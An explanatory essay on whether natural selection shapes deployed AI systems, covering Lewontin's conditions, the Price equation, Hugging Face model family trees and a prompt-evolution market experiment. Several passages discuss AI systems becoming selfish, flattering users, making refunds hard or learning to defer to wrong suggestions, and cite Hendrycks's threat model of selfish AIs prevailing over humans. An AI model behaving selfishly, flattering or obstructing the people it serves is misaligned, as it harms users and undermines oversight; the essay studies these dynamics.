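# Natural selection among deployed AI systems, and whether findings about parasites and mutualists apply to them

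## The argument and the biology it relies on

Natural selection is the process by which some variants become common because they leave more copies than others. Biologists use it to explain the traits of organisms, including parasites, which harm the host they live on or inside, and mutualists, which help their host and benefit from the relationship. Some philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued that natural selection also acts on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because people copy, alter and discard them in great numbers. If so, what biologists know about parasites and mutualists might help predict how AI systems will come to treat the people who run them.

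The behaviour of parasites seems a poor guide to how an AI system will act if it can plan. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle that infects an ant and drives it to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it. The fluke does not foresee this result. The behaviour evolved because flukes that happened to affect ants in this way left more descendants. An AI system can predict how people will respond if it harms them, and choose its actions accordingly. Such a system, here called a planner, might hold back where a parasite would not, because it expects people to switch it off. It might also find ways of exploiting people that a process without foresight would never have produced.

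The reply concerns the population of systems rather than the individual system. According to the reply, even if each system plans, nobody plans the mixture of systems in use. Systems differ, people copy some more than others, and the tendencies of the much-copied ones will spread, whether or not any system aimed at that. A population of planners could then change in a direction that none of its members chose, much as a population of flukes does. Whether this rescues the comparison with biology depends on several separate claims, which take a little evolutionary theory to tell apart.

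### What natural selection requires

The summary that most writers on the subject use comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

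Lewontin wrote of the three conditions that "while they hold, a population will undergo evolutionary change". In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called them necessary as well as sufficient, so selection stops if any one of them is removed. Fitness here means the expected number of copies that a variant contributes to the next generation, and heredity is the resemblance between a copy and its original. A lineage is a line of descent in which later members inherit something from earlier ones.

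The list's omissions matter as much for AI as its contents. It doesn't specify how traits are inherited, so teaching would do as well as genes. It also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. On Lewontin's account, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other. The list doesn't require life either, and one of Lewontin's own examples is a chemical mixture.

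The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed template RNA (a molecule that carries genetic information) in a test tube with the building blocks of RNA and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme makes occasional mistakes, which produce variants. The experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying to some of the mixtures. In those mixtures, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. Over 41 minutes, the original would double ten times and the variant twenty and a half times, increasing the ratio of variant to original by a factor of about 1,400. If one molecule in a thousand were resistant at the start, the variant would make up nearly 60 percent of the mixture by the end, provided the ingredients did not run out. Without the interfering substance, both kinds doubled every minute and neither gained on the other. The variant's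 advantage therefore depended on how well it suited its surroundings, so changing the surroundings could change which molecule became more common.

The arithmetic of selection is the same for anything that makes copies. If a variant has share *p* of the population and fitness *w*, and the average fitness of the population is *W*, then its share in the next generation is *p* × *w* / *W*. A variant's share therefore grows if it is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit. No individual has to change for this to happen, and the reply about AI populations relies on that fact. In the Darwinian model of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), for example, two lineages keep exactly the behaviour they started with, but the population's average behaviour shifts because one lineage's share grows at the other's expense.

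Godfrey-Smith (2007) argued in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's summary needs some tightening. Hendrycks adopts a stricter version from that paper for the AI case, which requires that a trait go together with leaving more copies at least partly because the trait *causes* the extra copying. Suppose the AI company with the best sales staff happens to make long-winded systems. Long-windedness will spread because of the sales staff, so it would be a mistake to say that the market had selected for long answers.

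### Hosts, parasites, mutualists and AI systems

Parasites and mutualists live on or with another party, called the host. A parasite lowers its host's fitness while living off it, and a mutualist raises its host's fitness and benefits in turn. The common cuckoo is a parasite because it lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which then raise its young. The algae inside reef-building corals are mutualists. The coral gives them shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and they give the coral up to 90 percent of the organic material they make.

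These words describe effects, and the same organism can move from one category to the other. Hendrycks gives the example of human gut bacteria, which help digest food in exchange for a place to live but can multiply out of control and cause illness once antibiotics have killed their competitors. Lewontin's example of the mould *Aspergillus* is more instructive because it shows that something can spread well inside a host while destroying the host it needs in order to be copied. A mutant particle in the mould's cells suppresses the normal version and takes over any cell that contains both, but cells containing only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant, while selection among whole moulds favours the normal form, and the two pressures balance.

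In the AI case, the hosts are the people and firms that run and maintain the systems. A firm has no offspring, so its "fitness" has to mean something like how well it survives and grows. The possible parasite or mutualist is the deployed AI system, which is a model that someone is using, together with its instructions and tools. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, set by training. A system that acts over many steps is usually called an agent.

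In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built each agent from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tool for submitting answers, and a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions. All twenty agents in a population had the same model and tool. They differed only in the prompt, which was also the only part that passed, with alterations, from an agent to its successors. The heritable part of an AI system may therefore be only a few sentences long. In other cases it may be the whole set of weights, or the method a company uses to train its next model.

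The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains how philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator is something that copies itself or is copied, such as a gene. An interactor is something that meets its environment as a whole and does well or badly there, such as an animal. For AI, the weights and prompts are the replicators, and the running system is the interactor. Customers deal only with the running system, and they keep or drop it according to how it behaves.

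People do most of the copying. An operator starts a thousand more instances of an agent that works. A user borrows someone else's prompt and changes two lines. A developer adapts an older model or trains a new one on its outputs (a technique called distillation). Even a company that trains a model from scratch tends to reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before, and Hendrycks counts this as heredity too. For now, people also decide which systems receive computing power, and hence which lineages grow, as Harris points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026).

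### From Butler to Hendrycks

Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, made the comparison less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, with usefulness to people in the role of natural selection. In his account, useful machines get successors and useless ones die out, as clocks might one day give way to watches. He expected machines to become supreme in the end, leaving humans in the position of "the horse and the dog".

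Yet Butler also thought the machines would be kind. People look after their animals because they need them, and machines would need people even more, to feed them, repair them and above all to make new ones. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs", he wrote, at least until machines could reproduce without help. (None of this reassured him. The letter closes by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.)

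Dependence on people does not by itself imply kindness towards them. The liver fluke depends on ants and cattle, yet it harms both. Selection favours kindness only if machines that treat people well leave more successors than equally dependent rivals that treat them badly. Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with Butler's sentence about kindness and make the same objection, that a lineage can live on human resources without gaining any advantage over its competitors by contributing to human welfare.

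The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin returned to the subject in *Artificial Life*, a paper written in 1990 and printed in 1991. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve, and that economic incentives made this unavoidable. Their nearest existing example was the computer virus, which met most of their criteria for life but fell short on evolution. Random changes to a virus's code almost always broke it, so viruses evolved mainly through the programmers who rewrote them. Farmer and Belin did not think this dependence on people disqualified something from counting as life, because many natural organisms also cannot exist without others. They described the relation as a symbiosis in which one species engineers the genome of another to the advantage of both.

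They also saw that this kind of evolution would differ from Darwin's. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed, wrongly, that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. But an engineer who sees that a feature would be useful can add it to the next model, and change by design is much faster than change by trial and error. Farmer and Belin expected the products themselves to eventually take over the design work. Their paper therefore gives grounds for an objection to the whole comparison with biology, because a process with that much foresight may have little in common with the one that produced flukes.

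People now discuss the argument in the form Hendrycks gave it. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states will wear down the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. Natural selection also tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads the system's own information at others' expense. Hendrycks therefore expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish. Hendrycks concludes that AI systems meet or will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and that the only open question is how intense the selection will be. On this view, it will be intense if systems adapt quickly, many different ones exist and competition is strong.

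The better-known argument for worry is "instrumental convergence", the thesis that a sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve itself and gain power because these help with almost any goal. Hendrycks's argument is about which systems get copied rather than what a planner would conclude, and it allows for systems that harm people "with or without intent". The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts the alarming conclusion but finds it strange that the evolutionary argument has had less attention. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things, whereas instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together.

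### The argument in five premises

Put so that each step can be examined alone, the argument for applying the biology of parasites and mutualists to AI runs as follows:

1. Deployed AI systems vary, and copying passes their differences on.
2. Competition makes the amount of copying depend on the systems' traits.
3. This selection is strong enough, relative to deliberate redesign, to set those traits.
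4. It works whether or not the individual systems plan.
5. The findings about parasites and mutualists rest on conditions that populations of AI systems share.

If all five hold, those findings are evidence about how AI systems will come to treat the people they depend on. Unlike Hendrycks's version, this argument does not assume a bad outcome. Biology includes mutualists such as corals as well as parasites such as flukes, and we would have to use the findings to determine which is the better model for AI.

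The argument requires variation and heredity. If everyone used one model with one set of instructions, selection would have nothing to act on. If systems differed but each new generation bore no resemblance to the last, a successful variant might spread for a while but would have no effect on later generations. The character of AI systems would then depend on whatever their makers had most recently put into them.

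Systems can also vary and breed true while their traits make no difference to how widely they spread. Microsoft's Internet Explorer is a partial example. Hendrycks notes that it owed part of its position to websites that required it and to users being unable to remove it. To the extent that AI systems spread in this way, through contracts, defaults and bundling, the mix in use will change without any pressure on how the systems behave. Internet Explorer eventually lost to browsers that worked better, though, so such protection may only delay selection. Strictly, selection does not need competition for scarce resources, only unequal rates of copying, as Lewontin's bacteria show. The second premise includes competition because it is the most likely reason for people to copy some AI systems and drop others.

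If selection is real but weak, the first two premises would be true but would hardly matter. A market might favour slightly more manipulative assistants by a small margin each month, while every new release overwrites the result with whatever the developer decided on. To predict how AI systems behave, one would then study developers, their aims and the pressures on them, rather than parasites. Hendrycks's remark that only the intensity of selection remains in question is therefore a larger concession than it seems, since a sceptic can accept all of Lewontin's conditions and still dispute the intensity. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the main published reply to Hendrycks, accordingly concerns the limits of natural selection as well as its power.

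Foresight by designers threatens the third premise, and foresight by the systems themselves threatens the fourth, along with the answer to the original puzzle. If all capable systems reached the same conduct by reasoning, whatever tendencies they had inherited, selection would have no differences in conduct to act on. Or they might foresee which traits were going to spread and design their successors accordingly, in which case the population would change by plan after all. In either case the objection stands, and we can learn little about systems that can plan from facts about creatures that cannot. But if the fourth premise is true, the ability to plan is one more trait in which systems differ, and selection will favour it or not according to its effect on copying.

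The fifth premise could fail even if AI systems evolve by natural selection in the fullest sense. Lewontin's conditions guarantee change but don't determine its direction. Biologists' findings about parasites and mutualists are much more specific, and depend on conditions such as how a parasite gets from one host to the next and whether a host can cut off a partner that gives nothing back. Where AI populations lack the condition a finding depends on, selection will still change them, but the finding gives no reason to expect change in the same direction. The premise may hold for some findings and fail for others, because they depend on different conditions.

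## Variation, copying and inheritance among deployed AI systems

The first premise is that deployed AI systems vary and that copying passes on their differences. Whether it holds depends on what one takes to be evolving, and there are three plausible candidates. The first is the frontier model family, the successive releases of a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The second is the set of models that people make by further training ("fine-tuning") an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The third is the written part of a system, which can be its prompt or an agent template (a ready-made bundle of instructions, tools and settings). The generation lengths below are rough.

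| | Frontier model families | Descendants of open-weight models | Prompts and agent templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Training data and methods, and the resulting behaviour | Weights, after further training | Wording, tools and settings |
| What passes on | Weights to running copies; data and methods to the next release | The parent's weights | Text and settings |
| How faithfully | Exactly between running copies, loosely between releases | Closely, with deliberate changes | Exactly, until someone edits |
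| How many | A handful | Hundreds of thousands on public record | Unknown, but very many |
| Length of a generation | Months to a year | Days to months | Minutes to weeks |

### Few families, many prompts

Companies run huge numbers of copies of each frontier model, but the copies have the same weights. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. Selection among frontier models can therefore act only on differences between model families, of which there are few.

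Suppose there are five families of equal size, and one has a trait that gets it copied 10 percent more per generation than the others. Its share would take about fifteen generations to grow from 20 to 50 percent. With a new generation every six months, that is more than seven years, and the company would rebuild the model each generation, possibly removing the trait. Selection would have little effect before the next redesign unless the advantage were far larger than 10 percent or the company were unusually conservative about changing the model.

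With so few families, chance can also look like selection. If one ranks five families by growth and again by a trait that has no effect on growth, the two rankings will match exactly or be exactly reversed one time in sixty. Someone who checked sixty such traits would expect to find one that seemed to explain the differences in growth. If one family drove out all the others within a generation or two, all its traits would become universal, including those that had nothing to do with its success, and little variety would remain for selection to work on.

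Prompts, the heritable part in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, are a much better candidate. Anyone can copy one exactly in seconds, change a line and try the result the same day. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* equates a generation with one cycle of improving a model or agent, so a generation of prompts may last no longer than one revision. The 10 percent advantage that needed seven years among frontier families would need about fifteen weeks among prompts revised weekly.

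An exactly copied prompt can produce different behaviour on a different model, so when a provider replaces the underlying model, thousands of agents may change at once even though nobody has edited their prompts. The model also limits what behaviour a prompt can produce. If training has made a model refuse to lie to customers, selection among prompts will not produce an agent that lies to them successfully unless some wording gets round the refusal. Prompts give selection many variants and short generations, but the model's developer largely sets the range of behaviour they can produce.

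### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open-weight models come between these extremes, and they leave a public record. Most of that record is on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models. It listed 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026). Uploaders can name the model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, not just its architecture or code.

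A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its parent and changes as it trains on new examples. Developers can also make a descendant by adding a small trainable part (an adapter) while leaving the parent's weights unchanged, by storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantization), or by merging two or more parents.

New variants of AI models appear every day. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure the same month as over 300,000. The two counts differ by about a factor of two, so the size of even this well-documented family is uncertain.

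Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) published the most detailed study of these trees, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the records of 1.86 million models and used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. They scored how similar two models were by the terms their metadata shared, giving rare terms more weight, and then compared parents with children, siblings with siblings, and so on. For this comparison they used only fine-tuned models, each of which has a single parent.

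Members of the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect if traits pass from parent to child. But siblings usually resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because they had moved away from it in the same direction. If the changes were random copying errors, each child would drift in its own direction, and siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent.

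Laufer and colleagues then traced particular traits through the trees. The licence changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 recorded inheritances, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the agreement too, but children of Gemma models that had a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains that requirement. The stated task changed in 23 percent of cases. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English alone. Their documentation was on average about half as long as their parents', and around 30 percent of derived models had pages with phrases such as "automatically generated".

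Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market or developers' habits. That may be right, but metadata records what uploaders declare, which can differ from how a model behaves. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English examples may list only English, although the model still handles French. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the website's forms and tools also affect what people report. The metadata doesn't show whether a model flatters, deceives or helps its users, which are the traits that matter for a comparison with parasites and mutualists.

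The trends also do not show that permissive licences or short documentation make a model fitter. Laufer and colleagues compared child models with their parents, which shows what changes during copying. Detecting selection would require comparing the parents with one another to see whether those with a given trait had more children.

What counts as a copy is also unclear. In the same data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, while the most downloaded was a model for detecting explicit images. A model can serve millions of people without having any descendants. Since the argument concerns deployed systems, the best measure of fitness would be how much each variant is used, which neither the number of children nor the number of downloads measures directly.

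In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) estimated the "relative fitness" of models using a formula devised for citations of scientific papers. In their version, the number of fine-tuned descendants eventually approaches e^λ − 1, where λ is the model's relative fitness, so a model with λ = 5 would end up with about 147. They obtained λ by fitting the curve to each model's past growth, so it summarises success without linking it to any trait. They also found that growth patterns differed by the company that released the model, so a well-known name may account for some of the "fitness".

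Of the 4,121 base models that Bhandari and colleagues examined, 52 accounted for 80 percent of all fine-tuned models. Selection on traits is strong if traits explain this inequality, but if luck or reputation explains it, whatever traits those 52 models happened to have will have spread anyway. Either way, there are fewer independent competitors than a count of two million models suggests.

Most lineages are also short. In the fine-tuning trees that Laufer and colleagues analysed, 191,072 models had a recorded parent, but only about 21 percent of these had a recorded grandparent, and about 6 percent a great-grandparent. When other kinds of descent are included, a few lineages reached nearly 40 generations. Selection can build on its earlier results only where the descendants of successful variants have descendants of their own. Open-weight models offer far more variation than frontier families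 do, but only a minority of their lineages have lasted long enough for much change to accumulate.

### Lasting without being copied

A system can also become common by staying in use while others disappear. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that by August no model released that year had entered the site's 25 most downloaded. Biologists disagree about whether survival without reproduction is natural selection. They face the same question with organisms such as Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that keep sprouting from one root system.

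Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, distinguishes survival that only filters what already exists from survival that builds something new. When beads of different sizes pour through a stack of ever finer sieves, only the smallest reach the bottom, but no new kind of bead appears. Cumulative selection requires new variation to keep arising, some states to last longer than others, and each state to resemble the one before it. It does not require a population or copying.

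Arthur illustrates this with a lock that has 23 wheels of letters and must show a particular phrase. If all the wheels spin at random once a second, the phrase will take around 10²⁵ years to appear. If each wheel stops as soon as it shows the right letter, a single lock will show the phrase in about ten minutes, without ever being copied.

A company's customer-service agent could change in the same way even if the company never ran more than one. If staff keep rewording its prompt, undoing any change that is followed by complaints and keeping the rest, then after a year the prompt will consist of wordings that were not followed by complaints. Some of these may have improved the service, and others may have made it harder to complain. The staff may never have noticed which kind they were keeping.

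Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, treat persistence as a useful way of describing systems without clear lineages, not as a causal explanation that rivals Darwin's. Among AI systems, a trait can become more common if firms retire some systems and keep others, but it can go beyond the range already present only if firms also create new variation by modifying the survivors. Lewontin's second condition covers survival as well as reproduction, so a system that stays in use for another period can be counted as having left one copy of itself, and the same arithmetic then applies to both survival and reproduction.

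### Separating selection from redesign

The third premise says that selection is strong enough, relative to deliberate redesign, to set the traits of AI systems. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 turns this into something one can measure. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

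Here *z* is a system's value for some trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w* across the population. Δ*z* is the average trait value of a system's copies minus its own value.

The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of overall growth. A population that doubles without changing its composition shows no selection.

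E(wΔz)/w̄ is the transmission term, where E is an average over the population. It gives the average change from original to copy, with each original weighted by its number of copies. Anything that makes copies differ systematically from their originals contributes to it, including deliberate redesign, careless editing and running an old prompt on a new model.

Suppose the trait *z* is the fraction of conversations in which an agent flatters the user, and *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves. Half the agents have a *z* of 0.2 and leave 0.8 copies each on average, while the other half have a *z* of 0.6 and leave 1.2. The mean of *z* is 0.40 and the mean of *w* is 1. The average of *w* × *z* is (0.8 × 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.44, and subtracting 1 × 0.40 gives a covariance of 0.04. If the copies are faithful, the mean trait therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.44. It rises because the agents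 that flatter more now make up 60 percent of the population, even though no agent has become more flattering.

Suppose that developers notice the problem and lower the trait by 0.05 in every copy. The transmission term is −0.05, the total change is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, and the mean falls to 0.39. Selection still favours flattery as much as before, but the developers' change outweighs it. Someone who looked only at the averages would see a slight improvement and might wrongly conclude that the market was indifferent to flattery.

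The selection term also depends heavily on how much the trait varies. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes the covariance as the product of the intensity of selection and the variance of the trait. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in flattery gives an agent 0.1 extra copies, and the variance is 0.04. If the two halves had values of 0.39 and 0.41 instead, and flattery had the same effect on copying, selection would move the mean by only 0.0001. So a few similar frontier families could face strong market pressure and still change very little through selection among them.

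The biologist George Williams proposed that selection shapes hereditary information only if it changes that information at least several times as fast as other processes do. Frank expresses this comparison as a ratio, dividing the selection term by the transmission term when the two have opposite signs. In the example the ratio is 0.04 to 0.05, or 0.8, so redesign has a larger effect than selection. If the developers had lowered flattery by only 0.01, the ratio would be 4 and the mean would rise to 0.43. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about the size of this ratio for a particular trait and population over a particular period.

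The choice of period matters because selection and redesign may proceed at different speeds. If users choose among the agents four times before the developers intervene once, and the two groups keep the same rates of copying, the mean rises from 0.40 to 0.53. A single correction of 0.05 then lowers it only to 0.48. Frank points out that the ratio also changes over the course of evolution. Once nearly all agents are flatterers, little variance is left, and selection slows even if users like flattery as much as before.

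One could measure both terms for open-weight models by giving parents and children the same behavioural test. The selection term would be the covariance between the parents' scores and their number of descendants, divided by the mean number of descendants. The transmission term would be the child's score minus the parent's, averaged over all pairs. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation is about 5,000 characters shorter in children than in their parents, which is a transmission term for a trait of little importance. A company with records of its agents' versions and usage could do the same calculation for prompts.

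The equation has already been applied to things people design. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) uses it to study the rules of online communities and describes everything outside the selection term as "stochastic", or random. That label would be misleading for AI, because deliberate redesign also falls outside the selection term.

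In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested the equation on language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more probable. The population was the set of possible answers to prompts, and an answer's fitness was the factor by which a training step changed its probability. Whether a given answer agrees with the user does not depend on which version of the model produced it, so the transmission term for this trait is zero.

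In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied by condition, and each condition was run three times. When suggestions were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right only 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The selection terms, summed over training, matched the measured change in deference to within 0.016 on average in every condition. Deference was not itself rewarded, but it spread because it was associated with correct answers.

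That result complicates the contrast between selection and deliberate redesign. If we compare one release of a model with the next, everything that happens in training belongs to the transmission term. Frank notes that selection at a lower level, such as among the genes within an individual, appears as biased transmission at the level above. So part of what looks like redesign may be selection among answers during training, with results the developer did not intend.

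Some critics, including the biologist Martin Nowak, have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations once we know which members descend from which, but defends it as a way to separate selection from other causes of change. It cannot forecast anything without assumptions about how fitness and transmission will behave. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe their use of it as accounting. A covariance also does not establish cause. In the example of the company with the best sales staff, long-windedness would have a positive selection term even if no customer cared about it.

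Market pressure can contribute to the transmission term by influencing how developers redesign their systems. Developers may have reduced flattery because they disapprove of it, or because a competitor was winning customers with a blunter product. They might also increase it after seeing that flattered users renew their subscriptions. When developers respond to the market in these ways, comparing the sizes of the two terms would understate its influence. A large transmission term therefore would not show that developers are free to give their systems whatever character they like.

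## Markets as a source of selection

The argument's second premise is that competition makes how much a system is copied depend on its traits. Economists made a similar claim about firms decades before anyone made it about AI. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a market keeps the firms that make a profit and removes those that make losses, whatever their owners intended.

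Alchian argued that firms cannot choose whatever will bring the largest profit, as economists usually assumed, because the result of every choice is uncertain. He argued that economists can still predict which kinds of firm will become common. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, soon the only cars still moving will be on that road. Their drivers were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, without any driver changing route.

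Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says it has not changed its workforce in response. Firms that already used little labour now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. Interviews with employers would not reveal this. Similarly, asking AI companies what they want their products to be like would not show which products will spread.

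Firms that survive competition may be mediocre, since they only have to do better than their actual competitors, and they may also have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So if one prompt template out of a million stays popular for years, that alone does not show that it is good.

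Selection also needs heredity, and in Alchian's account firms supply it by imitation. They copy what successful firms have in common, often imperfectly, and some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) described something closer to genes in a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things. Routines persist and are hard to copy exactly because much of the knowledge in them is tacit (people know how to do the work but have not written it down). Firms that are doing badly search for better routines, and this search is the counterpart of mutation.

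Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the older assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that competition would make them behave this way even if a close look at them suggested otherwise. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing the claim with formal models of an industry and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. It is therefore much safer to claim that a market selects among firms than that it selects the best possible ones.

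Selection among firms extends easily to AI systems. Suppose a company tries several customer-service agents, drops those that lose money and gives more work to the rest. Other companies see it growing and adopt similar agents. This can happen without anyone knowing why the agents succeed. If one agent saves money partly by making refunds hard to get, other companies may copy it because they credit its politeness, but the obstacles to refunds will spread too.

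Prompts are easier to copy exactly than routines are, but they are also easier to rewrite. According to *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006), an evolutionary theory of firms needs only slow and imperfect adjustment, not a counterpart to genes. If every operator switched at once to the best available prompt, customers would have few differences left to choose between. But operators would need to know which prompt is best, and Alchian's starting point was that people in business often do not know such things.

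### Twenty agents and a payment rule

Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether a payment rule could change a population in this way, using agents that differed only in their prompts. In each run, 20 agents answered 25 rounds of arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit.

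When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the experimenters replaced it. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for the replacement. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rules either. Strategy therefore cannot explain the results, though agents that knew the rules might behave differently.

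These rules put most of the original agents on course for bankruptcy. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the agents were right 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

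| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy and token use both rose in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With only ten runs, neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.117 and 0.129 after correction for multiple tests). Still, they suggest that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. In the Price equation, this tendency would belong to the transmission term.

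Some of the improvement in the market that fined errors may have the same cause. Its agents ended up significantly more accurate than the neutral ones but did not use significantly more tokens, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the agents' longer answers to selection.

The market that charged for tokens gives clearer evidence of selection. It replaced agents as often as the neutral condition did, and rewriting, if it had any effect, pushed accuracy up. Accuracy still ended at 10 percent instead of 67 percent.

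### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it was linked to token use, even though nobody there paid for wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so selection did not create it. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Late prompts in the token market included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

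Accuracy was a correlated trait, meaning one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose an agent's number of copies, relative to the average, depends only on its token use *t*:

w/w̄ = c − b × t

Here *c* and *b* are constants, and *b* is positive because tokens cost money. The selection term for accuracy *a* is then

Cov(w, a)/w̄ = −b × Cov(t, a)

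Agents that use more tokens are more accurate, so Cov(t, a) is positive and charging for tokens lowers accuracy, even though the formula for copying does not include accuracy. If the covariance were zero, charging for tokens would not change accuracy. Giving the agents a calculator might bring the covariance close to zero, because an agent could then be accurate while using few tokens.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that researchers already understood, but other links are harder to foresee. As an example, they cite the finding that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated matters. A firm that keeps its cheapest or fastest agents may therefore be selecting for something it has never measured.

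The lineage counts suggest a second way that unmeasured traits can spread. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Any heritable quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread through the population, whether or not the quirk saved tokens. The same could happen when one model family drives out its rivals.

The experiment shows that a simple market rule is enough to produce such changes, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the population size, the rewriting instruction and the number of rounds after a pilot. The agents did not trade or communicate. The researchers describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm, a standard optimisation method in which a programmer sets up selection on purpose. Most importantly,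 the token market paid in full for wrong answers. Few customers who checked the arithmetic would keep paying if nine in ten answers were wrong.

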